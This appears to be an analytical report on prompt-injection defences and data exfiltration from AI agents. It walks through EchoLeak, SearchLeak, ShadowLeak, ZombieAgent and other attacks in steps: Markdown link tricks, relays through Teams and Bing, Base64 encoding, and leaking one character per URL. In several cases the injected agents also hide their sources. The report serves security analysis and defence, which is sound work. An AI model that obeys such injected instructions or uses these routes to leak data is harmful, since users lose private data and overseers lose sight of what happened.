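Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, which shows little about how it would perform against someone who studies it and designs an attack to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers of that kind. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks by the user and ten to stop prompt injections. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attacks in which a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how well each one worked, and used the scores to write better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

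Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. In the team's own tests with a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2%. Adaptive attacks did much better:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
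| Meta SecAlign | Adversarial training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Many of the successful texts looked harmless. One claimed that a new company policy required the agent to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A classifier that flagged such a sentence would also flag many legitimate ones. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

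The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Marta's attacker might lack these advantages, although anyone who can obtain a copy of a classifier can get the same scores in private. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all and did not try to measure the effort required. Microsoft's classifier also failed in a real product in 2025, when researchers got an email past it in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

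The LLMail-Inject contest shows how much effort an attack takes when the attacker gets less feedback. Its 839 participants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps each email had passed, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers. They made 461,640 submissions, 370,724 of them in the first phase. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, escape the detector and make the model call the email tool with exactly the right recipient and content. Fewer than 1% of the first-phase submissions succeeded. Participants had to weaken their instructions to hide them, so emails that escaped detection triggered the tool only about 4% of the time, compared with 19% for those that a detector flagged.

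Persistent attackers still got past a detector with a high detection rate. The LLM judge flagged 99.4% of the first-phase emails that triggered the tool. But on the level where participants had to steal a financial figure from another email, 32% of the teams that tried eventually beat the judge when it protected GPT-4o-mini. With all the defences active, 17% of teams still succeeded. Across the contest, teams that beat the judge made an average of 506 unsuccessful submissions first, compared with 89 for teams that beat the text classifier.

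For the second phase, the organisers improved the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. No submission then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed too many things at once to tell which change was responsible. Nasr and colleagues, however, found that their attacks got through even a combination of several filters. The attackers' resources may explain the difference, since the contest's second phase lasted five weeks and the organisers gave participants neither scores nor an automated search.

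### Prompt defences compared with an allowlist

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested defences of the prompt and defences of the last link on the same agent, which ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The agent had a secret software key in its input. A user asked it to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to contact an outside server and include the key in the address. Without defences, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a filter on the answers would have missed those attacks.

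For the comparison, the researchers used one version of the attack and ran it 30 times against each defence.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the key | Runs in which the request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags around outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

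With the allowlist in place, the agent was still manipulated into trying to send the key every time, but the software checked the destination after the model had made its decision and refused each request. The tags made no difference on their own. Adding them to the hardened prompt reduced the number of runs that leaked the key from 20 to 17, which could easily be chance.

The comparison favours the allowlist in one respect, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the list. The zero therefore follows from the design of the test, and confirms that the check works but not that an attacker couldn't find a way around it. The authors warn that adaptive attackers might use obfuscation, other encodings or different channels, and that in practice an attacker could go through a compromised website on the list. They also made the attack easier by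 using a minimal system prompt and putting the secret directly in the model's input. They did not test an input classifier, so the experiment shows only that an allowlist did better than instructions to the model.

Moving the check to the last link does not help much if the check still has to recognise an attack. Rahman and Kim built a guard that searched the agent's outgoing requests for the secret token. When the injected text included an instruction to disguise the token, for example by reversing it, the guard cut the overall success rate only from 57% to 50%. A second version decoded all the disguises its designers had expected and stopped all of those attacks, but it failed every time against ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. An allowlist isn't vulnerable to disguised tokens because it checks only the destination, but it also blocks legitimate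 requests to servers outside the list.

### Newer models resist far more injections

The strongest evidence for the other side is a test in which all 720 injection attempts failed against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud. In the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded.

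Auto mode screens the input and also guards the last link. A probe scans what the agent's tools return and adds a warning to the model's input if the text looks like an injection. A classifier then reviews each action before the agent carries it out. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) explains that the classifier receives the proposed tool calls but not the results of earlier ones, because those results might contain text aimed at the classifier itself. Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve an action that would send code or secrets outside, but a model still has to recognise that an action would leak data.

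Most of the resistance seems to come from the models' training. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Without its safeguards, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so its automatic review made a much larger difference.

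Other results show a similar improvement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, records no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 card, reports that adaptive attacks on programming tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says its later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. However, outside researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections.

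The published results for OpenAI and Google are less favourable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 system card gives a low failure rate for injections typed directly into the chat, but higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content, as Marta's attacker's do. For Google's Gemini models, *Prompt Injection Robustness* (hugobowne) gives attack success rates of up to 75.6% within 100 attempts. That figure is from a Gray Swan benchmark, developed with the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reported in an April 2026 system card.

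Developers test their products in different ways, so their own figures are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Meta tests its guardrails on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, where they cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. One of those guardrails is a version of PromptGuard, a classifier that Nasr and colleagues bypassed more than 90% of the time.

OpenAI's ChatGPT has also resisted attacks better than the model alone. Rahman and Kim tried their reworded pages on it, and all 48 valid attempts failed, although some of the same texts had always worked on gpt-4o through OpenAI's API. They could not tell whether a classifier, a different model or some other part of the product was responsible.

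### What got past auto mode

Willison warned that a malicious software package might get past auto mode, and several people have since reported attacks in which the agent ran an attacker's code. veganmosfet started Opus 5 in auto mode on a project that contained a single picture, and the agent downloaded and ran untrusted code in 6 of 10 trials. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack that spreads injections across the source code of a software library. When a user asked the agent to check the library's security, the attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and on Codex with automatic review.

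The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 to download an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it. The attacks worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version (Crosley, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*). In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026) later added a reader's correction that the model never followed an instruction planted by the attacker. It ran code that looked normal in an environment the attacker had prepared. A perfect detector of injected instructions might therefore have found nothing to flag.

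These cases used different attacks from the 720-attempt test, so they don't contradict it, but they show how much a result depends on the attacks that the testers thought of. They also show that checking the agent's actions has limits, because once the attacker's program is running, it can contact a server itself, without another tool call for the classifier to review. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no sensitive credentials, and Willison agrees.

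### What a low success rate says about a persistent attacker

Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, using the usual 95% confidence limit and assuming the attempts were independent. But the test repeated each of its 72 scenarios ten times. If the repetitions of a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

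The kind of attacker matters more than the sample size. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attackers tuned theirs to the defence they were attacking. The low rate shows that attacks developed on one model mostly fail on its successors. It is weaker evidence of how well Opus 5 would resist someone who spent weeks attacking it.

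Repeated attempts helped attackers a lot against an older model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If each attempt had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% within 30 attempts, so some tasks or attacks must have been much harder than others. In a restricted programming environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts suggests that repeated attempts now help attackers much less, at least over a short series.

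Marta might see only one attempt, because an attacker with an account on the same product can practise in private and send her the email once it works reliably. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can send the same email to many companies. At a success rate of 0.09%, an email that 100,000 agents process would be expected to work on about 90 of them. Low success rates are still useful, since they stop careless attackers and make a working attack harder to develop, but they don't give the guarantee that the last-link school wants from a deterministic block.

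### What detection offers that blocking does not

A detector can warn a company while an attack is still under way. Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to the system where its customers' security teams monitor other threats, so that they can connect an injection with related incidents and see how far an attack has spread. With the sender's address and text from an alert about the email to Marta, the security team could find the same email in other inboxes and remove it before another agent processed it. The address wouldn't establish who the attacker was, but it could help investigators find out. In 2009, similar clues let Lockheed Martin recognise a new email from an attacker it had met before.

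Detection also covers more kinds of harm. A classifier that recognises the malicious email would protect Marta whether the attacker wanted to steal the bank details, delete them or change the number on an invoice. When the classifier makes no mistakes, it doesn't make her agent less useful, while an allowlist may stop the agent from opening a legitimate website. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tried, but they still call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy.

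Blocking the last link can also raise an alarm if the company records the blocked requests. When Lan and colleagues gave their agent harmless pages in 120 control runs, it never contacted the attacker's server. This is only limited evidence that a blocked request signals an attack, because the harmless pages had no reason to mention that server, and ordinary work can also produce requests to unlisted domains. But a blocked request containing the company's bank details would be a clear sign of trouble. The alarm would come late and would show the request's destination but not the email behind it, so the company would need a log of what the agent had read to trace the instruction.

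## How did data keep leaving Microsoft 365 Copilot after each fix?

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files, meetings and chats. An attacker who gets instructions into its input can therefore reach private data through Copilot and needs only a way to send it out. Microsoft has blocked several methods of sending data out, and researchers have kept finding others. Their reports run from 2023 to December 2026 and cover several related products. Microsoft later renamed one of these, the chatbot Bing Chat, to Copilot. Copilot Personal is for consumers, Microsoft 365 Copilot is for companies, and Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out longer tasks inside Microsoft 365.

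### Bing Chat and its content security policy

Johann Rehberger found the earliest of these leaks and described it in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. An attacker could place instructions in a comment or advertisement on a web page. If a visitor then used Bing Chat on that page, the chatbot would summarise the page and the conversation, encode the summary and write it into the address of an image on an outside server. The visitor's browser would then request the image immediately, as Marta's did.

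Rehberger reported the leak on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that a fix was in place. The old attacks no longer worked, which Rehberger attributed at least partly to a new CSP. The CSP allowed images from only four addresses, all belonging to Bing, because Bing Chat sometimes had to show pictures it had created. Researchers later used one of those addresses, www.bing.com, to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

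### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and on 11 June Aim Labs published the details under the name EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

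An outsider who can't use a company's Copilot can still email its employees. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so the attacker needs an email that this search will retrieve. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes one long email that repeats the same instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Searches of this kind often compare short passages with the question, so an email that covers many subjects should match more questions. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked, but in Aim Labs' tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

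The attack then got past Microsoft's defences in four steps.

1. **Evading the classifier.** Aim Labs got the email past Microsoft's injection classifier by wording the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioning Copilot or AI.
2. **Evading link removal.** Copilot followed the instructions, picked the most sensitive information in its input and added it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally deletes links to outside websites from its answers. But Markdown, the notation in which it formats them, offers two ways to write a link. The address can come directly after the link's text, or a label can stand there and the address can follow on another line. Microsoft's filter recognised only the direct form, so the labelled link stayed in the answer.
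3. **Removing the click.** Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which needs no click. Markdown has a labelled form for images too, and the filter also missed that one.
4. **Passing the CSP.** The CSP on Copilot's page stopped the browser from requesting an image from the attacker's server. Aim Labs searched the domains that the CSP did allow and found a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses on request. Copilot now wrote an image address on the Teams domain, with the attacker's address and the stolen data inside it. The browser contacted Teams, and the Teams server contacted the attacker's server, which logged the data.

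The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image.

Microsoft's outbound blocks made Aim Labs work much harder than Rehberger had in 2023. The labelled link still needed a click, and the CSP stopped the labelled image. The first relay Aim Labs found, on SharePoint, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Ravia calls the search through Microsoft's services tedious, but once Aim Labs had finished it, the same method could work against any Copilot customer. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent it.

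Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot later began to strip labelled links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. Both changes affect what the model reads. The CSP had also allowed every address on bing.com, and it still did a year later.

### Why an allowlist does not stop a relay

Security engineers call the Teams step server-side request forgery, which means that an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider chose. The weakness is much older than AI agents. Services that preview links, find similar pictures or import files from the web have to fetch addresses that users supply, so outsiders can use them as relays unless their builders restrict which addresses they fetch.

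The CSP worked as designed in EchoLeak. The browser contacted only domains on the list, and no browser rule can control the requests that a Teams server sends. The link filter failed because it left in place some of the outside links that Microsoft had built it to delete. A programmer can correct a filter like that in one place, but ruling out relays requires checking what every service on every listed domain does with a request, and checking again whenever one of those services changes.

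For Copilot this would have been a large task. The CSP that Ravia published has 29 different entries, and 11 of them contain a wildcard that admits every subdomain. The SharePoint wildcard admits every customer's site, including any that an attacker sets up, and the SharePoint relay used such a site. Aim Labs used a server that Microsoft already trusted, much as attackers got around data execution prevention by using code that the program already contained.

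### SearchLeak

Researchers at the data security company Varonis used a different method, which Taler (2026) describes in *Reprompt*. A web address can contain a search term or a question, which the website fills in for the visitor. Copilot Personal treated such text as the user's own prompt, so one click on a link to Microsoft's genuine website could start a data theft. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, and the attacker got past Copilot's guardrails by making requests twice. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026.

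An attack like this defeats any defence that tells the model to distrust outside text, because the attacker's words arrive as the user's input. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how the same method worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search, in an attack now listed as CVE-2026-42824. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the version for companies to have stronger guardrails.

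1. The victim clicks on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot reads the search term in it as instructions, searches the victim's mailbox and writes the title of an email into the address of an image.
2. Copilot converts any HTML, the code of web pages, in a finished answer into plain text, so that the browser won't act on it. But the answer appears on the page piece by piece while Copilot is still writing. The browser requests the image as soon as the code for it appears, and the conversion comes too late.
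3. The CSP would block a request to the attacker's server, so the image address points to Bing's search by image. That service accepts the address of a picture, and Bing's own server fetches the picture in order to analyse it.
4. The picture's address is on the attacker's server and contains the email's title. The attacker reads it in the server's log.

In the demonstration, the stolen title contained a security code for logging in. The same method could reach anything the victim's Copilot could search, including calendars and company files. Anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a real Microsoft domain.

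Varonis considers all three flaws necessary to the attack. The search link let an attacker get code into the answer, the delay kept Copilot from making that code harmless in time, and Bing let the request get past the CSP. Microsoft could therefore have broken the chain by fixing any one of the three flaws, two of which concern how data leaves.

The severity of the flaw is less clear. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026), Microsoft labelled it critical but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Varonis, Aim Security and most of the other companies in this series sell security products and gain from alarming discoveries, which is a reason for caution about how they describe the flaws. But Microsoft's fixes confirm that most of the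 flaws were real.

### Ways out that bypassed the chat page

In May 2026, data could leave through Copilot Cowork by a route that the CSP on Copilot's page did not cover. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork does not ask before sending messages to its own user.

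Messages covered by the exception go only to the user, but Teams and Outlook can load images from outside servers when the user opens them. PromptArmor, a company that looks for security risks in AI products, put its instructions in a skill, a file describing how Cowork should do a particular task. Users often download skills from the internet. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork looked up download links for the user's recent files, put them into image addresses and posted a summary to the user's own Teams account. As soon as the user opened the message, Teams sent the links to the attacker's server by loading the images. The links worked for anyone who had them, so the attacker could download the full files.

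The attack succeeded in all five trials, although only 5 of the skill's 81 lines were malicious. Five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, which would still be high. The trials began with a setting that switches between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, Cowork leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly. A more capable model can therefore do more damage if it still follows the injected text.

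PromptArmor classed this as a risk in Cowork's design and published it as a warning to users. It gave administrators a way to block downloads from SharePoint, which would make the stolen links useless. But employees could then open the protected files only in a browser and could not print or sync them, or use them in Word or Excel. Commenting on the case, Willison said preventing exfiltration was still the biggest challenge in designing agents.

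Cowork also ran code in a sandbox without network access. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows that a file service outside the sandbox would fetch any address the code gave it. Until Microsoft fixed the flaw on 19 August 2026, an attacker could use that service to send commands into the sandbox and get data out.

One day earlier, Microsoft had patched Copilot Personal against an attack that needed no relay. In *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Copilot insisted that this was impossible, but its explanations mentioned an undocumented setting that, when added to a link, made the prompt run automatically. The prompt in the researchers' link told Copilot to collect data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, encode it, add it to the address of a web page and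 summarise that page. To read the page, Copilot had to request that address, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

SearchLeak had to exploit two flaws to get data out: the late conversion of HTML and the relay through Bing. CoSnitch used an ordinary feature that contacted the attacker's server directly. Encoding the data also helped it get past filters that look for passwords and keys in outgoing requests. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft has not disclosed how it fixed the problem.

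### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year later. Each attack begins with an unread email and takes effect when the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three different ways the attacks sent data out.

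In one attack, Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing passed the data on to the attacker's server. In another, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link. The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox that should have had no network access. The researchers bypassed this restriction and sent the data directly to an outside server.

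The Bing attack is the most telling of Cato's three because it shows that attackers could still use Bing as a relay after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak. Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June, after the fix, and advised companies to review every allowlisted domain that fetches addresses for its users. Cato reported its three attacks between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft closed the new route through Bing only on 15 November.

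The other two attacks relied on things Copilot does besides answering questions. An assistant that displays text and images can leak data through its page, and if it also writes files and runs programs, there are more ways for data to leave that have to be secured.

| Attack | Way in | What Microsoft blocked | How the data left | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Text on a web page | Nothing that stopped outside images | Image on the attacker's server | CSP, June 2023 |
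| EchoLeak | Email | Outside links; images from unlisted domains | Labelled image, relayed by Teams | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Link containing a prompt | Some requests, but not when repeated | Requests to the attacker's server | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link containing a search | HTML in finished answers; images from unlisted domains | Image loaded early, relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
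| Cowork messages | Skill file | Unapproved messages to other people | Image in a message to the user | No patch announced; administrators can block downloads |
| Cowork sandbox | Code in a skill file | Network access for code | File service outside the sandbox | August 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Link that runs a prompt | No block on the address reported | Copilot's own request for a web page | August 2026 |
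| ReLeak, images | Email | Images from unlisted domains | Image, relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | No block on the link reported | Link in a saved file, followed by Microsoft's software | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Network access for code | Python program that evaded the sandbox's limits | 17 September 2026 |

### What the blocks achieved

Some of these failures have straightforward remedies. EchoLeak's labelled links worked because the filter and the page interpreted the same text differently. A vendor can prevent this by having one program interpret the answer and pass on only the links and images it permits. Varonis recommends fixing SearchLeak's timing flaw by cleaning the text when the browser displays it. Microsoft could also make Cowork get approval before it messages its own user, although users would then have more messages to approve.

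Relays are harder to eliminate one by one, but a stricter rule could stop images from leaking data through them. If Copilot's page never loaded an image from an address that the model had written, the images in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak would not have loaded, regardless of what Teams or Bing would fetch. Users would lose some images, and the rule would not stop leaks through the saved files, the Python programs or Copilot's requests for web pages.

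The blocks made attacks harder, as Aim Labs' search for a relay shows. But they protect customers only until someone finds a way around them, and a vendor can't count on that person being a researcher who reports it.

The number of successful attacks doesn't show how often the blocks hold, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. The series is better evidence of how complete a vendor's list of channels is likely to be. Microsoft missed Bing twice, even though it runs Copilot, Teams, SharePoint and Bing, could inspect every relay in the table, and had the public example of EchoLeak to learn from. A smaller company whose allowlist names other firms' domains doesn't have that access to the services behind them.

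That counts against the strong thesis, which relies on a guarantee at the last link. But better detection might not have prevented the leaks either. Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop the emails in EchoLeak and in all three ReLeak attacks, and Opus 4.7 followed the malicious skill every time. In these cases both the earlier layers and the last one failed, for unrelated reasons.

Repairs also took weeks or months. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in about ten weeks and the Cowork sandbox in eight. EchoLeak took about four months, Reprompt five and CoSnitch eight. Until each fix, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it against customers who didn't know it existed. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so most customers had nothing to install.

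### Whether anyone used these attacks

Researchers demonstrated all the attacks in the table, and no criminal or spy is known to have used one. Microsoft told Aim Labs that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. Cato knows of no use of ReLeak, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also reports. For SearchLeak and the two attacks on Cowork, the researchers describe only their own tests.

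A victim would have had little chance of noticing the theft. EchoLeak's email prevented Copilot from listing it as a source, and Cowork's activity display never showed the contents of the message it had sent. On the network, CoSnitch's request looked like any other Copilot page request. Microsoft could more easily look for the relayed attacks, because the stolen data passed through its own Teams and Bing servers. If those servers recorded the addresses they fetched, Microsoft could search the records for signs of theft. Its assurance about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than a customer's failure to notice anything.

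## How much can leak through web addresses the agent may not alter?

CoSnitch worked because Copilot could write stolen data into a web address and then open it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent this by letting their agents open only addresses that already exist somewhere else. An agent under this rule can't add Marta's bank details to an address. But it still chooses which of the permitted addresses to open, and an attacker who can see the choice learns something from it. Researchers have extracted names and other short secrets this way. How much an attacker can extract depends on how many addresses the agent can choose from and how many it may open.

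### ShadowLeak

The restructuring email that OpenAI quotes as a well-disguised injection came from an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware explains how its researchers used the email to make Deep Research send them an employee's name and address. They needed several attempts.

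1. They told the agent outright to send the data to a web address, and it refused. It also refused when they pretended that a user had asked for this.
2. They asked the agent about its tools and learned of one called browser.open, which requests a web address directly. When the email named this tool, the agent sometimes tried to use it, but the request often failed.
3. They told the agent to keep trying and blamed the failures on the internet connection. More requests went out, but some of them lacked the data.
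4. They told the agent to encode the name and address in Base64, supposedly for security, before adding them to the web address. The attack then succeeded in every test.

Radware believes the encoding helped because the model encoded the data before passing the request on, so the software that handled the request received only a harmless-looking string. OpenAI's lower figure of 50% may refer to a different version of the email, since Radware wrote several.

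In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger writes that OpenAI introduced url_safe in December 2023 to prevent leaks through web addresses. It checks the images and links that ChatGPT displays, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research opened itself. Those requests came from OpenAI's servers, so neither a content security policy in the user's browser nor a filter on their company's network could have stopped them. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and Radware (2025) announced it on 18 September.

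### One address for each character

OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from changing web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address as it found it but would not add anything to it, even when told to. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, used to get around this rule.

Babo's email listed 37 ready-made addresses on the attacker's server, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. It told ChatGPT to find some sensitive information, put it in lower case and open the matching address for each character in turn. This let ChatGPT send out the information without breaking the rule against altering addresses. If Marta's account number began with 4071, ChatGPT would open the addresses ending in 4, 0, 7 and 1, and the attacker would read those digits from the server's log.

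Requests do not always arrive in the order the agent makes them, so Babo added a position to each address. The letter "a" as the first character then had a different address from "a" as the second. Ten positions require 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits.

Rehberger had already described the idea in 2023, and Tenable, another security company, used it against url_safe. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that url_safe accepted every address on bing.com. Bing's search results use tracking links on that domain, which redirect visitors to the sites Bing found. Nobody can alter these links, so a single one can't carry data that the attacker doesn't already know. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), the researchers had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet. To leak the word "hello", ChatGPT would display the five matching links one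 after another.

Tenable first told OpenAI about the bing.com weakness in December 2024. Babo reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent OpenAI a version that worked every time. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after Babo's first report.

### OpenAI's public-address rule

Under a stricter rule that OpenAI published in January 2026, ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address. A crawler is a program that records the addresses it finds on public web pages, as search engines do. OpenAI's crawler has no access to conversations or accounts, so the addresses it records are unlikely to contain a user's private data. It would not have recorded the image address in the attack on Marta, so ChatGPT would not have loaded the image.

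OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found two problems. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, as Bing does with its tracking links, so checking the first domain doesn't show where a request will end up. People also visit far more sites than any list contains, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings, and users would learn to click through them without thinking. The public-address rule depends only on whether the whole address is already public, not on the site's reputation.

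If an address has no match, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url. By March 2026 it also covered navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research. Deep Research had no such check at the time of the ShadowLeak attack.

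The warning depends on the user's judgement. OpenAI says it shows the user the information the agent would send, and its sample warning displays the address itself. An address like ShadowLeak's, which ended in a Base64 string, would mean nothing to most people. Blocking the request avoids this problem, but the agent then can't open legitimate pages the crawler has missed, such as a new article.

OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. An attacker can still leak data one character at a time by using a different address for each character, if all the addresses are in the crawler's index. Rehberger points out on Embrace The Red that OpenAI admits this in its technical paper, and that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has the 36 indexed pages needed for the letters and digits. An attacker could also prepare thousands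 of pages, one for each word. Rehberger still calls the rule a significant improvement, but he also worries about whether all of OpenAI's developers will apply it. The earlier check was missing from ChatGPT's apps for macOS and iOS.

### The nested links that Claude followed

Anthropic put a similar restriction on web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to read web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message, in search results or on a page it has already fetched. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025) tested it in the Claude app and found that it would not open an address Claude had composed.

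Anthropic's rule depends on where an address appeared, while OpenAI's depends on whether the address is public. An attacker can satisfy Anthropic's rule by putting links on a page that Claude reads. Ayush Paul published such an attack in July 2026 (summarised in Willison, 2026). It targeted Claude's memories of the user's earlier conversations. Claude's requests identify it by name, so Paul built a fake coffee shop website that sent Claude a special page and everyone else an ordinary one. On the special page, Paul wrote that AI assistants had to authenticate themselves by giving their user's name, and that the limitations of web_fetch meant Claude would have to navigate to the user's profile letter by letter.

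Each link led to a page with another set of links. dyb's blog post about the attack, *The Read-Only Lie*, counts 27 links on every page, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. To spell "ayush-paul", Claude opened the link for "a", then the link for "ay" on the next page, and so on for ten fetches. After about 30 fetches, Paul's server had the user's name, employer and home city. Paul had never told Claude the city, but Claude had inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon, so the attack also exposed a conclusion that was not stored anywhere.

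Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting web_fetch follow links in the pages it has fetched. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. The tool's documentation had listed the permission to follow such links since the release, next to a warning that some risk of leaks remained.

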